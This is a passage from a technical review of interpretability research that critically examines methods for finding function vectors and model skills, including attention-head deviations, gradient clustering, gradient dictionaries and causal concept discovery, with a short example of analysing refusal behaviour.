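| Random tokens, no repetition | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

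Total deviation is largest for the two kinds of prompt that require the model to use the context. Random tokens without repetition also produce unusual attention, because they look nothing like the corpus. For finding tasks, the content part seems more useful. It separates worked examples from random tokens by about seven standard deviations in both models. The attention part separates them by less than one, and in Gemma-2-2B its difference is in the wrong direction. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma 1 2B already has task-detection features on the answers before later heads read them.

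But the size of the deviation is a poor guide to how much the model relies on word order in an individual passage. In GPT-2, web text and random tokens have the same total deviation, 0.29, even though shuffling web text makes the model's predictions much worse. Among prompts of the same kind, the deviation is almost unrelated to how much the prediction depends on word order.

### Which heads deviate most

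To rank heads over a whole corpus, Adler and colleagues average each head's contribution over all contexts with the same type of present token, compare that average with the prediction, and then average over types. They ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small because other researchers have already worked out what many of them do. The top 20 were:

| Role | Heads | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding position in the text | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
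| Copying names | 5 | 11, 12, 13, 18, 20 |
| Moving topics or phrases | 4 | 6, 8, 14, 16 |
| Induction | 3 | 9, 15, 17 |
| Unclear | 3 | 4, 10, 19 |

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor", an induction head at the next "Ms" attends to "Okafor" and makes it a likely next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links these heads to in-context learning in general. Wang and colleagues found 11 name-copying heads in a study of sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom thanked", where the answer is "Ann". Five of the 11 are in the top 20, where chance would put one or two.

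The ranking therefore finds some heads that serve in-context learning but misses others. The induction heads L5H1 (layer 5, head 1) and L7H2 show two of the four largest increases in deviation when text repeats, yet neither ranks in the top 20, because ordinary text seldom triggers them. Heads that always attend to the previous token rank near the bottom, although induction heads depend on them. Such a head's average behaviour is a statistic about pairs of neighbouring words, which the mean field reproduces. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is a general pattern, in which one head labels every token by a fixed rule and a later head uses the labels to retrieve something specific to the context.

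Induction heads are also not the best benchmark for a search for function vectors. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads, which have the highest average indirect effect, the causal score that Todd and colleagues use to choose heads. The top 2 per cent of heads by each measure did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm.

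In Gemma-2-2B, some function-vector heads are near the bottom of the corpus ranking. Four heads that changed their output most on prompts with worked examples were among the 15 heads, out of 208, with the lowest deviation on web text. These heads behave predictably on ordinary text but change their behaviour when the prompt shows a task, so a label-free search that kept only the top of the corpus ranking would discard them.

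The positional heads are a different kind of confound, because between 90 and 99 per cent of the variation in their output for a given token type depends on where the token is in the text. Three of them attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the amount of attention changes smoothly with distance from it. GPT-2 uses this positional information, since removing it from the heads' output raised the loss by 0.0117, about 38 times as much as removing the same directions from other heads in layer 1. The effect was largest when the model was predicting numbers. The deviation therefore reflects real computation, but none that corresponds to a task such as giving antonyms. Gemma-2-2B encodes position differently and has no such group at the top of its ranking.

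### Function vectors from task-specific deviations

To get a function vector, Adler and colleagues replace the corpus with prompts for a known task, such as "hot:cold, fast:slow, good:". For each head, they average the contribution at the final colon over a set $P$ of such prompts and subtract the head's mean field for colons:

$$\mathbf r=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{X\in P}\mathbf z_X-\hat{\mathbf z}_{\text{colon}}$$

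This vector is the head's task-specific deviation. They choose the ten heads with the longest $\mathbf r$ and add the sum of their vectors to zero-shot prompts, as Todd and colleagues do.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* used a similar subtraction earlier. It took a whole layer's average activation on worked examples and subtracted the average on general text. In GPT-J at layer 15, this raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent. The new method does the subtraction separately for each head and token type.

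The main test uses Gemma-2-2B and six tasks. Each task has 60 word pairs, which they split three times into 20 for making the vector and 40 for testing, giving 120 test queries. They crossed two ways of choosing ten heads, by average indirect effect or by the length of $\mathbf r$, with two ways of making the vector, by summing the heads' average outputs or their deviations. All four combinations use the same layer and strength. Accuracy in per cent:

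| Task | Causal heads, outputs | Causal heads, deviations | Deviating heads, outputs | Deviating heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Capital cities | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Country to language | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Country to currency | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |
| Average | 38 | 58 | 42 | 39 |

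Adler and colleagues conclude that choosing heads by deviation is about as accurate as choosing them causally. That holds for the averages of the two unmixed methods, 39 and 38 per cent, but not for individual tasks. The deviating heads fail completely on capital cities and currencies, while the causal heads do badly at translation. A head can change its output a lot on a task without much affecting the answer, and the two selections share only two or three heads out of ten. The deviating heads are mostly in layers 6 to 9, and the causal heads are in layers 12 to 15.

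Mixing the methods gave the best average accuracy. Subtracting the mean field raised the accuracy of the causal heads by 20 points, so the subtraction may be more useful for cleaning up a vector than for finding heads. Adding each head's vector at its own layer, rather than their sum at one layer, improved all the methods by about 13 points on average. It raised accuracy on translation to 71 per cent with the deviating heads and their deviations, but left accuracy on currencies at 0.

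The evidence that subtraction improves the choice of heads is weak. As a control, Adler and colleagues ranked heads by the length of their average output without subtraction, and accuracy on capital cities fell to 0. But the deviation ranking reaches only 1 per cent on that task in the main test, and at most 20 per cent with the other way of adding vectors. The causal ranking may also be noisier than necessary, since it used only ten corrupted prompts per task.

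On GPT-J, the combinations perform more evenly on each of the three tasks tested. The deviation ranking recovers four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues published, and every combination scores 84 to 86 per cent on antonyms, 76 or 77 on capital cities and 97 to 100 on past tenses. Ten random heads score at most 1 per cent. The ten published heads did far worse on past tenses in Todd and colleagues' own test, so the word pairs, the strength and other set-up details can matter far more than the choice between these methods.

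In GPT-2 small, the vector for capital cities made the model name a capital on all 120 queries, but the correct one only once. Counting any capital as a success would have hidden this failure. Decoding the vector shows that it promotes capitals in general, with a slight preference for those in the examples. It selects a category of answers but doesn't make the model apply the function to the query.

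### Computing cost and remaining labels

The clearest advantage of the deviation method is that it needs fewer model runs. Finding causal heads in GPT-J takes 448 runs for each corrupted prompt, one for every head, so the full ranking by Todd and colleagues would take about 200,000 runs. The deviation method measures all the heads in a single run on each correct prompt. It also needs the corpus average, but for GPT-J, Adler and colleagues estimated this from only 241 colons in web text. They say that one prompt showing the task can be enough, although their function-vector experiments use 20 word pairs per task.

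The corpus ranking needs no labels, since it uses only web text and the model's own activations, but it produces a list of heads, not function vectors. Making a vector still requires worked examples, so someone must think of the task first.

### Grouping deviations on unlabelled text

One way to remove this step would be to compute the deviations at many colons in web text and group the contexts where several heads deviate in similar directions. The average deviation within each group would replace $\mathbf r$. For example, a group of lists of opposites might give an antonym vector without anyone specifying the antonym task in advance.

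Adler and colleagues don't report trying this, and their method is recent enough that an attempt may not have been published yet. Three other studies do something similar with prompts from known tasks:

- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups prompts without using their task labels. In all three models tested, every group contained examples of only one task, but the prompts came from a pool of just four tasks.
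- *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) measures how far each head's activation on a task differs from its average over 22 tasks, then groups the tasks. The same five groups recurred in nine models. This is close to grouping by deviation, but it starts with labelled tasks and produces broad families of them.
- *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) groups attention patterns separately for each head, using 11 chosen tasks on computer code. Attention patterns show where a head attends, but not the content that it moves.

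Web text would be harder to group because it contains few clean demonstrations of a task and varies in many other ways. In GPT-2, many of the groups would probably reflect position or topic. For example, at the eight places where head L9H8 deviated most from its average, the deviation always decoded to the document's subject, such as basketball or British politics. The effect of position could be removed by fitting each head's output as a function of position and subtracting the fit. Topic would be harder to remove because a task like naming capitals also has a topic.

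The corpus ranking couldn't narrow down the heads either, because it averages over contexts first and puts some of Gemma-2-2B's function-vector heads last. The grouping would have to include all the heads and start from their deviations in individual contexts. A reasonable first test would be to mix a known number of worked-example prompts into web text, then reduce that number until the groups no longer recovered them.

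## Grouping a model's skills by their gradients

Web text can also be grouped by gradients. The gradient of a single prediction's loss measures how that loss would change if each weight changed slightly, so it shows how training on that prediction would alter the weights. If two predictions would alter them in similar ways, they may depend on the same part of the network. Gradient methods use this similarity as evidence that the two predictions rely on the same skill, whereas other methods compare outputs or activations.

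Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients for predictions $a$ and $b$, and let $\eta$ be the size of a small training step on $b$. The step changes the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g_b$, so the loss on $a$ changes by about

$$L_a(\theta-\eta g_b)-L_a(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle g_a,g_b\rangle$$

If the inner product is positive, training on $b$ also improves $a$. If the gradients are perpendicular, a small step on $b$ has almost no effect on $a$.

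### Clustering 10,000 predictions

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this comparison to look for what they call quanta. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill that a model has either learned or not learned. They worked with the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million weights apart from those that encode and decode tokens. From the test part of The Pile, a large text collection, they took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above 90 per cent. The method has four steps:

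1. Compute the gradient for each token, using the weights in the attention and perceptron layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. Take the inner product of every pair of gradients. This gives a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix $C$ of cosine similarities.
3. Convert each entry to an angular similarity, $1-\arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
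4. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the matrix as a network in which similar tokens have strong links, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

The method uses no labels or list of tasks, because the correct answer is the next word of the text. A person reads the clusters afterwards.

With 400 clusters, many showed a coherent behaviour. One contained numerical sequences that increase by one, and the predicted tokens were different numbers. Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", another contained predictions of a comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later", and a third contained predictions of a noun that the story had already mentioned. The third is closest to a function because the predicted noun depends on the story.

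### Same skill or same word?

Most of the 400 clusters predicted a single token. Michaud and colleagues inspected them and found that the predictions usually also shared a reason, but the gradient itself favours groups of this kind. Consider one weight matrix and one token position. If $\mathbf x$ is the input to the matrix and $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output, the gradient for the matrix is $\boldsymbol\delta\,\mathbf x^{\top}$. For two predictions, the inner product is then

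$$\langle\boldsymbol\delta_a\mathbf x_a^{\top},\,\boldsymbol\delta_b\mathbf x_b^{\top}\rangle=(\boldsymbol\delta_a\cdot\boldsymbol\delta_b)\,(\mathbf x_a\cdot\mathbf x_b)$$

The full comparison adds up many such products over layers and positions. Each product is large only if both the inputs and the error signals match, and the error signals depend on the correct next token. Suppose the model predicts "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". The inputs might have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both encode the antonym task, but the error signals might have a similarity of only 0.1 because the answers differ. The product is 0.08. Two predictions of "cold" for unrelated reasons might score 0.3 on inputs and 0.9 on error signals, which gives 0.27. With these invented numbers, the two "cold" predictions score as more similar than the two antonym predictions, even though only the antonym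 predictions share a function.

Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the encoding and decoding weights, partly because these gradients may reflect the input and output more than the computation between them. But the error signal also passes back through all the other layers, so leaving out those gradients doesn't remove the problem.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Before clustering, Michaud and colleagues excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them in early experiments. Copying, like giving antonyms, is one operation with a different answer each time. The method did group rising sequences, so it can sometimes group different answers, though numbers may be an easy case because their tokens resemble one another. Michaud and colleagues don't report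 a direct test, which would compare predictions of one word under several rules with predictions of several words under one rule.

Spectral clustering also puts each token in exactly one group and returns as many groups as the experimenter requests, so the 400 clusters are not evidence that the model has 400 skills.

### From a power law of use to a power law of loss

Michaud and colleagues wanted the clusters partly to test a theory of why larger models predict text better. The average loss of language models falls smoothly with size, roughly as a power law, although some abilities appear suddenly. The theory explains both with three assumptions. Skills are discrete, models learn the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which predictions use each skill follows a power law. For the $k$-th most used skill, the frequency is

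$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)=\sum_{k\ge1}k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose each prediction uses one skill, and its loss is $b$ if the model lacks the skill and $a$ if it has it. A model with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation replaces the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ beyond $n$ with an integral, which equals $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to the number of weights $N$, and the loss above $a$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Adding 1 to the exponent for model size therefore gives the exponent for skill use. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the number of skills it can learn from $D$ examples is roughly proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$,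 so the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

The theory works fairly well on data built to satisfy it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to say whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on individual tasks fell suddenly at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly.

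For language, they measured the loss of seven Pythia models but left the largest out of the fit because it didn't follow the curve. The loss of the other six fell with an exponent of 0.083. The theory then predicts a slope of −1.08 when cluster size is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. They measured −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Since the slope depends on the number of clusters, they plotted the results for many different numbers and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the curves.

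They describe the match as rough, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They also applied the clustering to a network trained on the 500 bit tasks, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, and recovered about −1.1. That error is larger than the gap between the predicted and measured slopes for Pythia. The method made the slope too shallow on the bit tasks, but the measured Pythia slope is already steeper than predicted, so if the same bias affected Pythia, correcting for it would widen the gap.

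Another difficulty is that the prediction comes from the average loss, while the clusters come from tokens with a loss near zero. Michaud and colleagues found that such tokens are by far the most common but contribute very little to the average loss. The clustering therefore measures the use of skills on tokens that have little effect on the curve it is meant to explain.

They found that the loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, which conflicts with putting each token in one cluster. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

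### How many skills the exponent implies

An error of 0.2 in the exponent has a large effect on the number of skills. According to the theory, the $n$ most used skills cover a share $s$ of all predictions when

$$n\approx\big[(1-s)\,\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)\big]^{-1/\alpha}$$

The table gives approximate results for the predicted and measured exponents, and for 0.2 on either side of the measured one:

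| Exponent of use, $\alpha+1$ | Skills covering half of use | Skills covering 90% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 19 million | $6\times10^{24}$ |
| 1.083 (predicted) | 2,400 | 630 billion |
| 1.24 (measured) | 10 | 8,400 |
| 1.44 | 3 | 110 |

The prediction and the measurement agree within the stated error, yet one implies that 2,400 skills cover half of all use and the other implies ten. When $\alpha$ is small, rare skills account for much of the total, so each further gain in coverage takes far more skills than the last. The figure of 630 billion is also much larger than the number of weights in the model whose gradients Michaud and colleagues clustered. The theory holds that a small model never learns most of the skills. Therefore, even if the theory is right, the cluster sizes don't determine how many skills there are.

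### Later tests of discrete skills

A power law in the loss is weak evidence for discrete skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* models datasets with percolation theory, which describes how clusters form and connect. In this model, the data form either separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law or one dominant smooth surface with few dimensions. Both structures can produce a power law in the loss, but only the separate clusters resemble a list of skills.

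Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden improvements directly, with a method that lets one prediction depend on several skills. They saved a model's weights at intervals during training and collected the weight directions along which the loss curved most sharply. If $\mathbf b$ is one of these directions and the weights move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, its contribution to the change in loss on example $x$ is approximately

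$$\langle\mathbf b,\nabla L_x(\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle\mathbf b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped the examples separately for each direction, so one token could belong to several groups. The clustering algorithm determines the number of groups from the data and leaves out examples that fit none of them.

The method was tested on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit, and grouping them by direction also recovered carrying, a skill that several digit positions share. This supports the idea that a smooth average can mask sudden gains, though it doesn't show that a model learns everything suddenly.

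Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, used this idea to build a replacement for a small network. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to write digits as English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. At successive points in training, they compared the gradient of each prediction with the average gradient over the training set. They then broke these values into units. Each unit either applies to a prediction or doesn't, and follows its own course over training. A model built from 13 units chose the same next word as the original in 84.7 per cent of cases. The method assumes that units are either on or off, so finding such units isn't evidence for that assumption. But most units also appeared in steps, which the method didn't require.

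The number of units again depends on a setting. Minniti and colleagues stopped adding units when the next one would explain less than 3 per cent of the original error. A finer decomposition had 22 units. They haven't tested the method on natural language or large models, and they don't know whether retraining the network would produce the same units. They drop the assumption that skills are independent. In their account, a network learns a skill earlier if more examples require it and if the skills the network already has make it easy to learn.

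Large models seem to learn tasks in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 tasks through the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed level, and the order in which tasks passed it had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The agreement disappeared when they measured accuracy relative to each model's best score. The result supports a shared order, but it is weak evidence about whether models learn tasks in discrete steps, because accuracy can pass a fixed level gradually and the checkpoints were about 20 billion training tokens apart.

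### A dictionary of training gradients

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, March 2026) applied the idea to a much larger model and replaced clusters with directions in weight space. The model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. Only LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices in the attention layers were trained, a total of 2.2 million weights in 136 small matrices.

Each document gives one gradient over these weights. The loss responds much more strongly to some weight directions than to others, and those directions would dominate a direct comparison. Rosser therefore estimated the curvature of the loss, kept the 50 main curvature directions for each matrix, and divided each coordinate by the square root of its curvature. That reduces every gradient to $50\times136=6{,}800$ numbers. After scaling the gradients $\hat g_i$ to length 1, a dictionary-learning algorithm approximates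 each one as

$$\hat g_i\approx\sum_{j=1}^{500}c_{ij}\,d_j$$

where the $d_j$ are the atoms and a penalty makes most of the coefficients $c_{ij}$ zero. A sparse autoencoder does much the same with activations. Unlike spectral clustering, the dictionary lets a document use several atoms. The whole procedure took about 25 minutes.

Rosser measured each atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 had one above 0.1. The top five covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting text into categories. Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures.

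These results also depend on the settings. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1, a typical atom applied to about 100 documents. A penalty of 0.01 raised this to about 2,500 and left only about 20 atoms with a coherence above 0.1, while a penalty of 1 set every coefficient to zero. With 500 atoms, the dictionary also split some behaviours, giving three atoms for grammar correction and five for code, so neither 500 nor 43 is a count of what the model learned.

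### What the atoms changed

Rosser converted five atoms back into changes to the adapter weights and added or subtracted them at five strengths. Each had its own set of 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and a text-matching rule detected it. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed it, with the highest and lowest rates over all strengths and both signs:

| Behaviour | Coherence | Without the atom | Highest | Lowest |
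|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The result for bulleted lists is strong, because the atom both produced and removed them and the effect grew steadily with strength. The increases for missing input and numbered lists are too small to mean much, since each is the best of ten settings on 100 questions. Code fell only to 28 per cent, although Rosser writes that all five atoms suppressed their behaviour to near zero.

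Suppression is also weaker evidence than amplification, because a change that simply damages the model can remove a behaviour. At high strengths, the yes/no atom made the model incoherent. The atom for missing input made the model reply "Okay." to incomplete requests, and applying it with the opposite sign made the model wordier, so the atom may partly control length. Rosser does not compare the atoms with random weight changes of the same size, which would show how much of the suppression is specific to the atoms.

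Coherence was a poor predictor of which atoms steered well. The bulleted-list atom steered well but ranked only 41st in coherence, while the far more coherent yes/no atom added 12 points at most. Rosser tested no atom with a coherence below 0.1, so the 457 untested atoms may include useful directions.

Four of the five most coherent atoms involve very short responses, such as a number, a label or "yes", so their documents may have similar gradients because the responses look alike. The exception is grammar correction, where the answer can be any sentence. The most relevant atom for function vectors is number 477, which combines synonyms, antonyms and rhymes and has a coherence of 0.185. Todd and colleagues built separate vectors for synonyms and antonyms, so this atom is coarser than the functions they studied.

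The fine-tuning data also limit what the method can find. Rosser reports that the atoms capture types of task rather than topics, but the data are a collection of tasks, with instructions that name them and responses that carry them out. The search uses no task labels, but whoever assembled the data had already made the tasks prominent. Rare behaviours may not appear in 5,000 documents. The claim that the gradients show what fine-tuning taught also goes further than the evidence, because gradients computed on the fine-tuned model show how each document would change the weights next, not how it changed them during training.

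### From weights back to activations

Neither method gives a function vector. A cluster is a set of predictions, and an atom is a change to many weight matrices at once. An experimenter couldn't add an atom to the residual stream, even though Rosser calls the atoms steering vectors.

Like the adapters that Mack and Turner trained, an atom can change different activations in different ways. Because it changes the query matrices, it also changes which tokens the heads attend to. An experimenter could run the model with and without an atom, average the difference in the residual stream at one layer across inputs, and use that average as a steering vector. The vector would lose any part of the atom's effect that varied with the input, so the experimenter would have to test how much of the behaviour it reproduced.

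Clusters are easier to use, because each supplies examples of a behaviour without anyone having named it. One could average the residual stream just before the predicted tokens in a cluster, subtract the average over ordinary text, and add the result to the residual stream on other prompts. The cluster's examples would replace the hand-made prompts in the usual recipe. If every example in the cluster had the same answer, the vector might only promote that answer, so the test prompts would need to call for different answers. Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Rosser reports trying this.

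The best evidence that such a conversion could work comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared learning during training with function vectors. They made a vector for each task from attention heads or from a whole layer, whichever worked better for the model. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. They also predicted the learning curves of tasks that combine simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it, from the vectors and the other tasks' curves. These predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model. Part of this may only reflect that tasks with similar vectors are similarly difficult, since unrelated tasks can improve at the same time. The study also started from 91 named tasks, so it doesn't show that clusters found without names would yield function vectors.

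## Searching from differences in the model's outputs

The searches so far use the network's internals, such as later activations, recurring directions, attention heads or gradients. Two other methods start from differences in the model's outputs. One searches for the few concepts that cause a behaviour to vary between prompts. The other trains small weight changes that make the model answer differently, then searches for a vector with the same effect.

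### Concepts behind a difference in behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with an imaginary case. Each prompt contains a short biography and asks whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model gives "yes" a high probability for lawyers and doctors and a low one for painters. For accountants and other middle earners, the probability is higher for men than for women. The answers therefore fall into four classes: high earners, male middle earners, female middle earners and low earners. Two concepts, occupation and gender, explain all four. The method receives the prompts and the classes, and must recover both concepts from the model's activations.

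It relies on two assumptions. If $\mathbf z$ lists the true values of the concepts for a prompt, the probability of class $c$ must have the form

$$p(c\mid\mathbf z)\propto\exp(\mathbf w_c\cdot\mathbf z)$$

so that each concept raises or lowers the log-odds between two classes at a constant rate.

The second assumption is that every concept is the "causal differentiating concept" for at least one pair of classes. This means that changing its value can move some examples from one class to the other, while changing any other single concept never does. Occupation is the differentiating concept between high earners and male middle earners. A male lawyer who becomes an accountant changes class, but a lawyer whose gender changes remains a high earner. Gender is the differentiating concept between male and female accountants.

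The assumption fails for some simple behaviours. Suppose a model refuses a request only if it is harmful and in English, and the two classes are "refuses" and "answers". The model would answer if the request were made harmless or translated into French. Either concept can therefore change the class, but the assumption allows only one to do so.

### Two losses and what they determine

Goyal and colleagues train a small network, the encoder, that reads the language model's final layer and outputs a short vector $\hat{\mathbf z}$ with one coordinate per concept. The first loss trains it to predict the class through a single linear layer $h$:

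$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}=-\sum_i\log h_{c_i}(\hat{\mathbf z}_i)$$

Here $h_{c_i}(\hat{\mathbf z}_i)$ is the predicted probability of the correct class for prompt $i$. Because the vector is so short, the encoder has to discard information that doesn't help predict the class.

This loss can't separate the concepts on its own. If men have a gender value of 1 and women 0, and high, middle and low occupations have the values 2, 1 and 0, an encoder could output these two numbers or their sum and difference. The linear layer could predict the classes equally well from either pair, because it can undo the mixing. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under the first assumption and with more classes than concepts, a perfect fit determines the concepts only up to an affine transformation, $\hat{\mathbf z}=A\mathbf z+\mathbf b$. The Jacobian fails to separate overlapping circuits for much the same reason.

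The second loss, the contrastive constraint, compares examples from two classes $k$ and $l$:

$$\mathcal L_{kl}=\min_{i\in k,\;j\in l}\big\|\hat{\mathbf z}_j-\hat{\mathbf z}_i-\hat{\boldsymbol\delta}_{kl}\big\|^2$$

The vector $\hat{\boldsymbol\delta}_{kl}$ can have only one non-zero entry, so the loss is low if some example in one class differs from some example in the other along a single coordinate. In practice, the algorithm takes an example from class $k$, samples five from class $l$ and keeps the best match, trying each coordinate for the non-zero entry. Across all pairs of classes, the chosen entries must cover every coordinate, so that the encoder can't leave out a concept.

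In the income example, a male accountant has the values $(1,1)$ and a female accountant has $(0,1)$. They differ in one coordinate, so the second loss can be zero. An encoder that outputs the sum and difference of these values gives $(2,0)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both coordinates now differ by 1, and $\hat{\boldsymbol\delta}$ can account for only one of them, so a squared error of 1 remains.

The mixed encoder can still satisfy the constraint for some pairs of classes. It gives a female lawyer $(2,-2)$, which differs from the male accountant's $(2,0)$ in one coordinate even though they differ in both concepts. The constraint therefore has to hold for enough pairs of classes to rule out every mixture. The second theorem states that, under both assumptions, an encoder that satisfies both losses recovers each true concept in its own coordinate, up to the order and scale of the coordinates. This is a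 stronger guarantee than any for the exponential version of deep causal transcoding, but nobody can check the assumptions on a real model whose concepts are unknown.

### Tests with known and unknown factors

Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, which they made by combining two or three random factors with linear or non-linear formulas. They measured how well the method recovered the factors using two scores. Disentanglement is 1 if each learned coordinate captures at most one true factor, and informativeness measures how much of the factors the coordinates capture together. Disentanglement was between 0.89 and 1.0 with the contrastive constraint. Two baselines without the constraint mixed the factors and reached at most 0.54, although their informativeness was nearly always 1.

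A second test used 20,000 real biographies and the activations of three language models. One baseline learned to reconstruct its input, and the other also learned to predict the classes.

| Model | Method | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction and classes | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| DistilBERT | Contrastive constraint | 0.91 | 0.99 |
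| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction and classes | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-7B | Contrastive constraint | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction and classes | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contrastive constraint | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The second baseline is the more useful comparison, because it also receives the classes. Its low scores suggest that the method separates the concepts mainly because of the constraint. But a formula based on gender and occupation produced the answers in this test, and the language models supplied only the activations. The test therefore shows that the method can find two planted factors among everything else a model encodes about a biography, but not that it can find the reasons for a model's own answers.

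Sparse autoencoders did worse on the same task. Goyal and colleagues tried published dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When they took the two features that best predicted the class, disentanglement averaged 0.08 over the smaller dictionaries. Choosing the best feature for each true factor, which requires knowing the factors, raised the highest score in any layer to 0.76. The comparison favours the new method because the dictionaries were trained without the classes, but it does show how hard it is to find a behaviour's causes in a large dictionary that has already been trained.

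Goyal and colleagues' only test on a model's own behaviour examined refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, and they repeated it on a Qwen model. The prompts were 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 500 that merely looked harmful. The researchers grouped the prompts into three classes by the probability of a refusal and learned two coordinates, without giving the encoder the prompt types. The three types separated along the axes of a plot, and the researchers interpreted the coordinates as harmfulness and topic. The separation is encouraging, but they based these names on the plot, and there are no true factors to compare the coordinates with.

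None of these experiments changes a coordinate inside a language model to test whether the model's behaviour changes. The interventions in the definition are on an assumed high-level model, and Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. The coordinates wouldn't be easy to use as steering vectors either. The encoder has several non-linear layers, so the change in activations that raises a coordinate can differ from prompt to prompt. Its input also comes from the final layer, and Todd and colleagues found that function vectors have almost no effect when added that late.

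### What the method is told about behaviour

The paper calls the algorithm unsupervised because it needs no labels for concepts such as gender, but it does need a class for every prompt. An expert can supply the classes, or a clustering algorithm can derive them from the model's output probabilities. Clustering avoids labelling prompts by hand, but someone still has to decide which output matters. For refusals, the researchers measured the probability of phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot", so they had already chosen the behaviour.

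The number of classes also limits how many concepts the method can find. The proof requires more classes than concepts, so three levels of refusal can support at most two concepts, even if the model uses more.

The researchers also used labels to choose settings. In the biography test, they chose the encoder's size by its disentanglement score on validation data, and computing that score required knowing each person's gender and occupation. They then reused those settings for refusals, where the true factors were unknown. The method is therefore best described as a search for unidentified causes of a behaviour specified in advance.

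Finding function vectors would require a different kind of class, one that groups predictions by the rule they follow. Clustering next-token probabilities, like clustering gradients, would separate antonym predictions whose answers differ. To group them, someone would already have to know that they share a rule, which is what the search is supposed to discover.

### Training adapters to answer differently

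An experiment described in a forum post does without behaviour classes. Mack and Turner's search rewards changes in later activations, whereas this one rewards changes in the probabilities of the next token. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen1.5-14B 20 times. Each run trained a set of 48 LoRA adapters, one per layer, which the post counts as a single LoRA. The loss has the form

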